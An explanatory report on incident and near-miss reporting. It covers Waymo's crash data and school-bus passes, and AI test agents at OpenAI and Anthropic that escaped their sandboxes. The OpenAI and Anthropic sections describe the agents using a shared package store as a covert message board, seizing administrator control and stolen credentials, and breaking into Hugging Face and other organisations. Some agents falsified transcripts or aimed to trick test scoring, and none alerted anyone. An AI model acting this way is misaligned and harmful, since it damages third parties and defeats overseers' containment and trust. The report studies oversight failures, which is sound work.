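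The data covered 6.1 million miles with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Of the 47 contacts, 18 actually happened. The other 29 occurred only in simulation and were near misses in which the operator prevented contact. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact in the simulation, but most takeovers have nothing to do with safety, so this doesn't mean that operators were usually wrong about a danger.

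| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle turning or crossing | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo, which was standing still in eight of them, and an operator can do little to prevent that. Operators could prevent angled collisions and sideswipes, so almost all of these were simulated. Five of the eight most severe events, those in which an airbag did or would have inflated, were also simulated. Someone who counted only actual contacts would have concluded that the main danger was being hit from behind.

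Schwall and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their model of other road users gave a single response to each situation, but real drivers' reaction times vary, and a slightly slower reaction could turn a simulated miss into a contact. The model was also proprietary, so outsiders could not easily check it.

This method depends on having an operator to take over, and a driverless vehicle has no takeover from the driver's seat to replay. By October 2025, Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, so in three weeks they drove as far as the operators had supervised in all of 2019. Waymo now bases its public safety claims largely on comparing its crashes with those of human drivers, which measures harm more directly but leaves out near-collisions.

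### What companies must report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

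A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if, for example, somebody died, an airbag inflated or the vehicle hit a pedestrian. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework* notes that the deadline used to be one day. Companies report other crashes of automated vehicles monthly. NHTSA confirms in a 2026 notice that the duty is limited to crashes, so companies don't have to report near-collisions.

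California used to require companies testing vehicles there to report disengagements, which occur when the automated mode is switched off. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, this rule covered precautionary and routine interventions and led companies to report many events that had no bearing on safety. But Schwall and colleagues had described the state's definition as limited to certain safety-relevant cases. If companies disagreed about what counted, comparing their totals would have been of little use.

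The department changed its rules on 28 April 2026. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from driving reliably. This removes many harmless events from the reports. It may also remove useful ones, because a test driver might take over from software that is working normally but has made a poor decision. Some of the 29 simulated contacts near Phoenix may have involved this kind of takeover.

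The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists other events that companies must report, including hard braking and vehicles that become immobilised. Hard braking is the closest of these to a measured near-collision, and regulators could use it to find near-collisions that nobody on board recognised. But the reports would also include sharp braking for a plastic bag, and they would omit cases where a car doesn't detect a cyclist and narrowly misses him.

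Since 1 July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, the state has also let police officers issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

A safety recall can also make near misses public, because a defect can require a recall even if it has caused no crash. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software because its vehicles could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). California had already barred Waymo's vehicles from freeways after several drove into active construction zones.

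### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 a school bus in Atlanta stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. While children were getting off, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the local station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of the event that month.

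NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media coverage. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The crash-reporting order did not require the manufacturer to report the incident because there had been no crash. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because Waymo's vehicles drove so many miles.

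The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras, which film vehicles passing while the stop arm is out. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the assistant chief of the district's police said that bus drivers had not told the police about any Waymo passing a bus. The police discovered the violations when they watched the video.

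School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that the district recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, so bus drivers may not have found another one unusual. The cameras had already identified the illegal passes, but someone still had to check which ones involved Waymos.

By 20 November, Austin ISD had counted 19 illegal passes of its school buses by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Its lawyers' letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), described a vehicle that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travelled to and from school. Waymo declined. When it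 announced a recall in December, it said its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo had also found the problem itself. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its own monitoring identified the first known event, on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta event happened that day too, but the descriptions differ and Waymo doesn't name the city, so it is unclear whether this was the same event.

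Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software was also designed to keep vehicles out of the way of buses. After the change, even with no sensor fault, it could classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move on.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events, so they took between 9 and 38 days to understand the defect. The company updated all its affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The bus cameras may have recorded the problem weeks before Waymo's first known event. FOX 7 Austin reports that the district had videos of 20 passes since the first week of classes in August. If any of them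 took place in August, the vehicle may have received the new release early, or the pass may have had a different cause.

### Whether the passes were near misses

The pass with a student still in the road was clearly a near miss for an injury. The others are harder to judge. Waymo argued that its vehicles could still detect and avoid pedestrians while driving past a bus, so a safeguard remained. The sensors made a collision less likely but could not rule one out, because a stopped bus can hide a child until the child steps out. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with the same generation of driving system hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

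The Santa Monica event also shows how a crash changes reporting. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo informed the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later.

A search of the taxis' logs for near-collisions would miss most passes of this kind, because when no child is in the vehicle's path there is no gap or closing speed to measure. A better screening rule would flag any vehicle that moved past a school bus while the stop arm was out. That rule works only if the vehicle's software correctly recognised the stop arm, and on at least one occasion the software did not identify it with certainty.

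On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Waymo's log might therefore label the bus as having no active signals, in which case a search that relied on that label would have missed the event. The bus's cameras recorded it independently.

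The automated vehicle was one of six that passed the bus during that stop. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, and four of them had passed before the assistant answered. Perhaps this made the bus look as if it was not loading, but a video cannot establish what the assistant thought. School Bus Fleet's headline presents human error as the NTSB's finding, but the agency's account was preliminary and it had not yet determined the cause. Attributing the event to the defect in the recall would also be a mistake, because the vehicle had stopped and requested help. The November update might therefore have worked as intended and still not prevented the pass.

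### After the recall

The passes continued after Waymo updated its software. The Austin district wrote that five of its 19 cases happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November describing the updates. Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November, so some of the vehicles in those five cases may still have been running the old software. The January cases happened almost two months after installation finished. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further pass on 25 March 2026.

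NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 9 November 2026, this one into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

A lack of citations is weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles no longer pass stopped school buses. Someone has to see or film a vehicle doing so before the police can cite it, and many school buses may have no cameras. The first event that Waymo itself identified did not lead to a citation. Waymo's own records would be better evidence if the company searched them for every encounter with a stopped school bus and checked what its vehicle did.

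NHTSA has asked for much of this. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to state how it had first learned of each incident, to supply video from 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after, and to report how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The 19 passes in Austin might be one in 50 encounters or one in 5,000, and the number of encounters would let investigators calculate the rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

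In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should take its vehicles off the road after documented violations. A rate would help answer this, but the Austin district did not have one in November 2025. The district considered the video of the student in the road and the continuing violations sufficient reason to ask Waymo to stop operating during school hours.

### News reports compared with mandatory reports

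The school-bus passes became public partly because of a television report. People who study AI failures often rely on such coverage, for example through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news stories submitted by volunteers. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (ICML, 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how well this database reflects what happens on the road.

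One study compared an incident database based on news reports with the collisions that companies testing automated vehicles in California must report to the state within ten days. Both sources record incidents, not near misses. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (r = 0.12). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news reports did not produce a significant correlation either.

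Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once from the database and once from the state's data. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent, given how often each phase occurred. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure used for the hospital reviewers, was therefore close to zero:

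kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The hospital reviewers had averaged 0.65. Using the database to decide which phase California's automated vehicles were in would have been little better than guessing.

The result partly reflects how the phases were defined. In 46 of the 85 months the database contained no incident, which put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The state's data never fell into that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month. The two sources could therefore agree in no more than 39 months, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40. They agreed in 13 of those 39. (The article gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85, so there may be an error in the dates or the count.)

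The raw counts were also weakly correlated, so the problem remains even without the phases. Neither count alone measures risk, because more collisions may only reflect more driving. The state also collects mileage, but Abraham and colleagues had these figures only for December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, incidents in the database per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant.

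Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can get more from the database by reading the individual reports. They used these reports to identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and the October 2023 incident that led to Cruise's withdrawal. They report that two of these events matched important changes in the data. But they already knew the industry's history and had the state's data, so hindsight may have made the turning points easier to find. A fairer test would give the same reports to experts who had not seen the state's data.

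## OpenAI and Hugging Face: warning signs understood after the breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual behaviour by agents at least three times in the previous seven weeks. They did not connect the break-in with their own tests until a week after it ended, when Hugging Face had already announced it. Hugging Face had to work out from logs what had attacked it, just as the school district in Austin had to search its own video to learn what Waymo's vehicles had done.

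The break-in was an incident because the agents took data and credentials. Some of the earlier events were smaller incidents because agents had reached the internet without permission. They were also near misses with respect to a break-in at another company.

### How the agents came to share a message board

Most of what is known about the earlier events comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI tests how dangerous new models might be by giving them hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off so that the results reflect the models' full ability. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular software weakness. Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to cut it off from the internet and other agents. But the agents could fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network, and many of them shared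 the same store.

OpenAI has traced the first file that an agent left in this store to 20 April. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet, failed, and left a file in the store by accident. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing file about proteins, left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

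OpenAI had unintentionally made both tasks impossible. Many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board.

### What staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI does not mention any of its staff noticing the message board before around 26 May, two weeks after the first note. The table lists what staff saw from then on.

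| Date | What staff saw | How they classed it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI gives no details | OpenAI gives no details |
| 27 June | Responders followed up an alert about probing of the internal network and traced it to an ExploitGym run | Not serious enough to stop the run | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
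| 5 July | Responders followed up an outage and found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | A security incident | They took the store offline, revoked credentials and brought a rebuilt store online |
| 19 July | Responders followed up an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Unexpected model behaviour, with no known link to Hugging Face | They began to stop ExploitGym runs within six hours |

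The May incident is the least documented. On 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI does not say whether the internal team knew about this. It has found no evidence that this activity, which came from an unrelated research project, led to the July break-in. Even so, the agents had already used Hugging Face users' accounts without authorisation.

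By 27 June the responders had established that agents in a hacking test were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the store the evening before. The alert concerned the probing, and nobody discovered the loss of control for almost nine more days.

That discovery came about because the agents sent so much traffic that the store failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found a user account that no staff member had authorised. OpenAI kept the old store's data, blocked the route the agents had used and, on 6 July, told JFrog, the software's developer, about the flaw.

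The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered. Yet an internal team had seen the message board in May, and the 27 June responders had described the store as one. Similarly, controllers at Reagan National had identified the dangerous point on the helicopter route, but the officials who could move the route had not acted.

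At first the repair seemed to hold. According to the logs, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed on 6 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached a public website, and later that day they set up a new message board. They got into Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July and remained active there until 13 July.

### How the two companies made the connection

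Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its security system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise, and several signals together revealed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know which model the agents used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer. It wanted to know whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

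On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the unusual account activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. Early on 20 July they shut down hundreds of message-board locations and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another outside company, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's store and the same account at the outside company.

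OpenAI discovered its role by trying to warn Hugging Face, a detail that Willison singles out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). It informed Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. OpenAI recognised its role nine days after the first confirmed disclosure of data by Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face had recognised the intrusion, though not its source, within about two and a half days.

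Luck played a part in this. The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says this activity had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there might have been no new alert to investigate. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI anyway from the name of its store, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name or whether it clearly pointed to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had recognised the name by 17 July, the companies could have made the connection when OpenAI got in touch as a customer.

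### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face published a much longer account at the end of July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its main figures. The company recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacker, dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters.

The account of the agents' actions came mostly from logs they had left on an outside computer they were using. Hugging Face matched these with its own platform's logs, so it could compare what an agent had tried to do with what the platform had recorded. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed to the account, so OpenAI's later report is not a fully independent check on it.

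The figure of 17,600 is a minimum because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days preparing outside Hugging Face's systems and about two and a half days inside them. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company corrected its wording about this timing.

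There were too many records for people to read quickly, so Hugging Face had language models analyse them. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

These logs could show what the agents had done to Hugging Face, but not what OpenAI's staff had known in May and June. Explaining why the agents had attacked required their transcripts.

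### Six days inside OpenAI

Three outside researchers examined those transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models.

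They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

#### Which records they used

One of their two main sources was OpenAI's copy of the message board, made on 20 July. The part of the store that contained the board held about 20 million files and directories. Agents had begun their messages with "zz", probably because the usual listing was in reverse alphabetical order, which put such entries at the top. About 1.2 million entries began this way.

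The 1.2 million figure counts entries rather than separate messages, however, because agents shared files by cutting them into pieces. About 87 percent of the entries were pieces of some 5,900 files, and about 63,000 others were individual messages. Including those the researchers could not classify with certainty, there were over 70,000 files and messages. The largest figure for the radar encounters near Washington also counted records rather than events.

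The other source was a set of transcripts. On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80, then about 200 more. It had picked these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as the names of services the agents had attacked. Such a search finds agents whose part in the attack investigators already understand, but it may miss those that planned or supported it in other ways.

The researchers traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them and concluded that the roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and put the share at about 30 percent, which is the first search's sensitivity in the terms used for screening rules.

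For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's address. This search found 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The researchers had repeatedly seen the word PHASEONE and taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. From the larger set of transcripts, they realised that it was part of an agent's name. One agent that used the name had given hundreds of assignments to others.

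#### How they estimated missing times

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover these for the whole set with the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example because it had asked the computer for the date. They estimated the times in between from the number of transcript entries:

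estimated time = earlier known time + (entries since then / entries between the two known times) × (later known time − earlier known time)

Suppose entry 200 of a transcript contains the time 14:00 and entry 240 contains 14:10. The estimate for entry 212 is 14:00 plus 12/40 of ten minutes, or 14:03. This assumes every entry took equally long. If the agent waited eight minutes for a program to finish at entry 205, the true time of entry 212 is several minutes later.

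To test the method, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly measured easy cases. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for this small sample were off by no more than a few minutes.

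Errors of a few minutes hardly affect the overall history, which spans days. But they could affect which of two agents appears to have made a discovery first, and the order of events may be wrong in parts of a transcript with few known times.

#### How they tested completeness

The researchers randomly sampled 100 messages that agents had written between 7 and 13 July, excluding pieces of files. They then had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had produced each message. If the transcripts were complete, the search should find an action for all 100.

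It found the exact action for 93. For six more it identified the likely author but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. It could not identify the author of the last one. (The categories in the published breakdown add up to 101, so there may be a small counting error.)

From this, the researchers concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. A sample of 100 supports these figures only roughly. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 86 to 97 percent for 93 successes and about 95 to almost 100 percent for 99.

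The test would also miss agents that communicated only outside the message board, because both the sampled messages and the search for transcripts depended on that board. Some agents did use other places, including outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that passed through its store. The researchers considered this estimate consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully.

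Agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts, and the researchers could not rule out falsifications that they had failed to notice.

### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not read them in six days. The researchers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. In a typical search, which the researchers call a sweep, the model read every transcript in sections, flagged passages that matched a description, and rated each for importance. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others and wrote a summary.

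One of the twelve sweeps looked for agents that had tried to warn a person about the hacking. The agents were the only witnesses to most of the events as they happened, so this sweep matters for any comparison with reports from pilots or nurses. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The sweep flagged ten cases in which an agent might have considered alerting somebody. On review, only three to six of these were real, and none of the agents in them alerted anyone. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to contact anyone.

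The researchers checked samples of the analysis by hand, but the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages, and individual messages made little sense without their context. They admit they often had to rely on the agents' conclusions, and describe several errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent that had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but its description did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive.

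The last error may have come partly from bias. According to Wijk and colleagues, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries might make the agents' motives look better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were. The analysts were also copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

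The findings, especially those about causes, are weaker because they could not be checked as thoroughly as a physician checks findings in the Global Trigger Tool. OpenAI explains the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test tasks online, but Wijk and colleagues believe that most agents focused more on learning how OpenAI scored the tests so that they could trick the scoring program.

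Their evidence is an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. When the AI had to choose a main motive, it chose the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications and acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the figures cannot settle the disagreement. Under either explanation, impossible tasks probably contributed, because an agent that cannot solve its task honestly has more reason to look for another way to pass.

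The researchers judge that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But without AI, they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time they had. They are more confident in their conclusions about simpler incidents, whose records people can read for themselves.

### Limits on scope and access

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that agents first gained administrator control of the store on 26 June and made their last significant attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. That period left out the events of May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that led to the 19 July alert. The parties also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response, and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

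Even within the agreed dates, almost all the records came from 7 July or later. The researchers saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, and no messages from the old board. OpenAI told them that replacing the store had erased those messages. But OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old store's data, so a copy may still exist.

As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent account of how staff handled the early signals. The outside investigation covers the agents' actions in July well but includes almost nothing about what people knew in May and June.

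OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public from what the researchers published. The private version contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. They could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the research model that carried out most of the attack.

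An obvious criticism is that a company under investigation should not set the dates, select the records and edit the result. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. The researchers acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions while they were drafting and negotiating the text.

They nevertheless stand by their conclusions on the questions they were asked, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text indicates otherwise. The history of the drafts gives this some support. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, and in the first draft the researchers warned that they could not draw confident conclusions from the records they had. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied almost all the relevant transcripts.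 The three also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming, about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the records.

### Whether staff should have acted sooner

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Whether staff should have acted on what they knew at the time is harder to judge, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A fair test has to leave out the break-in, the 1,200 agents and the further flaw in the store's software that let agents out again in July, because staff knew of none of these when they made their decisions.

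It also has to allow for false alarms. OpenAI does not state how many alerts its responders handled in those weeks or how many were harmless. It is easier to understand why staff let the run of 27 June continue if hacking tests set off dozens of false alarms a month than if such alerts were rare.

In the on-call staff's defence, ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an agent probing a network may seem to be doing its assigned task slightly in the wrong place. They had found an explanation for the alert, and OpenAI describes no sign at that point that anyone outside the company was affected. The staff may not have heard about the sighting in May.

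The agents were supposed to be isolated, but the responders had found them exchanging messages and using the store to reach other parts of the network. The test explained why agents would try this, but not why they were able to. That alone gave staff good reason to pause the run and inspect the store, even without foreseeing an attack on another company. An inspection might have revealed the administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before.

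The response of 5 July was much stronger, but the decision to resume two days later is more debatable. Staff had repaired the flaw they knew about. They also knew that agents had taken control of a system meant to help contain them, and they had the old store's data, from which they could have learned how widely agents were cooperating. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents within about a day of the restart. A small, closely watched run would have been an easy way to check the repair first, and the reasons for doing one were already clear at the time.

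There is too little evidence to judge how staff handled the sighting in May. Forbidden internet access was reason enough to find out how it had happened, and perhaps somebody did. The sighting may also have been the best opportunity to prevent the break-in. OpenAI reviewed transcripts after the break-in and found that the research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the message board and the internet access were available, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised ways to communicate. Staff could hardly have known this in May, before that review.

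Stopping the run on 27 June would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face. The agents escaped in July through a different flaw, which the repairs of 5 and 6 July had not fixed. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to question whether agents in a hacking test should share a store. OpenAI removed the store from this research environment after 20 July.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for such decisions. Unauthorised communication between agents will be enough on its own to trigger escalation. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also believes that its expanded monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it expanded the monitoring, and it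 gives no rate of false alarms. Staff had received an earlier alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and had let the run continue.

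## Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs and the disclosures by other laboratories

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations without permission, first in April. Anthropic could have read the transcripts months earlier. By September it had found a fourth case, and similar events at OpenAI, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute had become public.

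### The search of July 2026

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. It notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

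The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the connection was open. The three incidents involved six runs:

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
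| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran, and used credentials from one of them |
| Internal research model | 1 | The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

Almost all the delay in reporting an April incident came before anybody recognised the problem. Recognition took between 85 and 114 days, depending on when in April the incident occurred, and Anthropic told the organisations three days later.

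By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package removed it automatically within about an hour. The removal limited the damage but apparently did not lead anyone to Anthropic, and the registry's staff learned of the wider incident from Anthropic in July.

### One run in 23,501

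Six runs out of 141,006 is one in 23,501. In these tests, the models were instructed to break into something and ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests, so this rate does not show how often Claude attacks third parties when customers use it. Anthropic believes those filters would have stopped all three incidents.

The figure also understates the danger in the faulty tests. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of them the connection may have been closed. All six affected runs used environments from one supplier. The intrusion rate would be one in 100 if 600 runs had an open connection, and one in ten if only 60 did. Four of the six runs repeated a single test with an unlucky company name, so they are closer to one event than to four.

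### Why nobody had searched before

Anthropic found the incidents within a day of starting to look. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company had not looked earlier. In April it had put other work aside to strengthen its security, and it had been monitoring its internal coding agents. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company writes, especially those that outside partners ran. Staff watched some high-risk tests live, but generally an automated review covered only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

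Sampling works badly for rare events. If a reviewer picks a random fraction *f* of the transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six affected runs is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶

A random sample of 1 percent of the transcripts would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six runs with an intrusion, and a 10 percent sample about a 47 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 39 percent of the transcripts. A hospital can learn a lot from 20 patient records a month because injuries from medical care are common. Intrusions occurred in only one run out of 23,501, so finding them calls for searching every record with a narrow question.

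Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. Nobody had looked for internet access, probably because both companies believed that the test environment was sealed. OpenAI's disclosure contained no information about Anthropic's tests, but it gave Anthropic a reason to check whether its own test environments were sealed.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws, which can reward a model for cheating, contributed to the incidents.

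### The missing count of near misses

If the accident is an intrusion into somebody else's system, the near misses are the runs in which Claude reached the internet but did not break into any system. Anthropic's July account does not give the number of these runs.

A count of the runs that reached the internet would help explain the incidents. If 300 runs did so and 294 ended harmlessly, an investigator could compare the two groups and might find that the models mostly looked beyond their assigned target when they could not reach it, as Opus 4.7 and the research model did. If only seven runs reached the internet and six ended in an intrusion, the open connection alone would seem enough to explain the intrusions. The published figures fit both possibilities, which call for different precautions.

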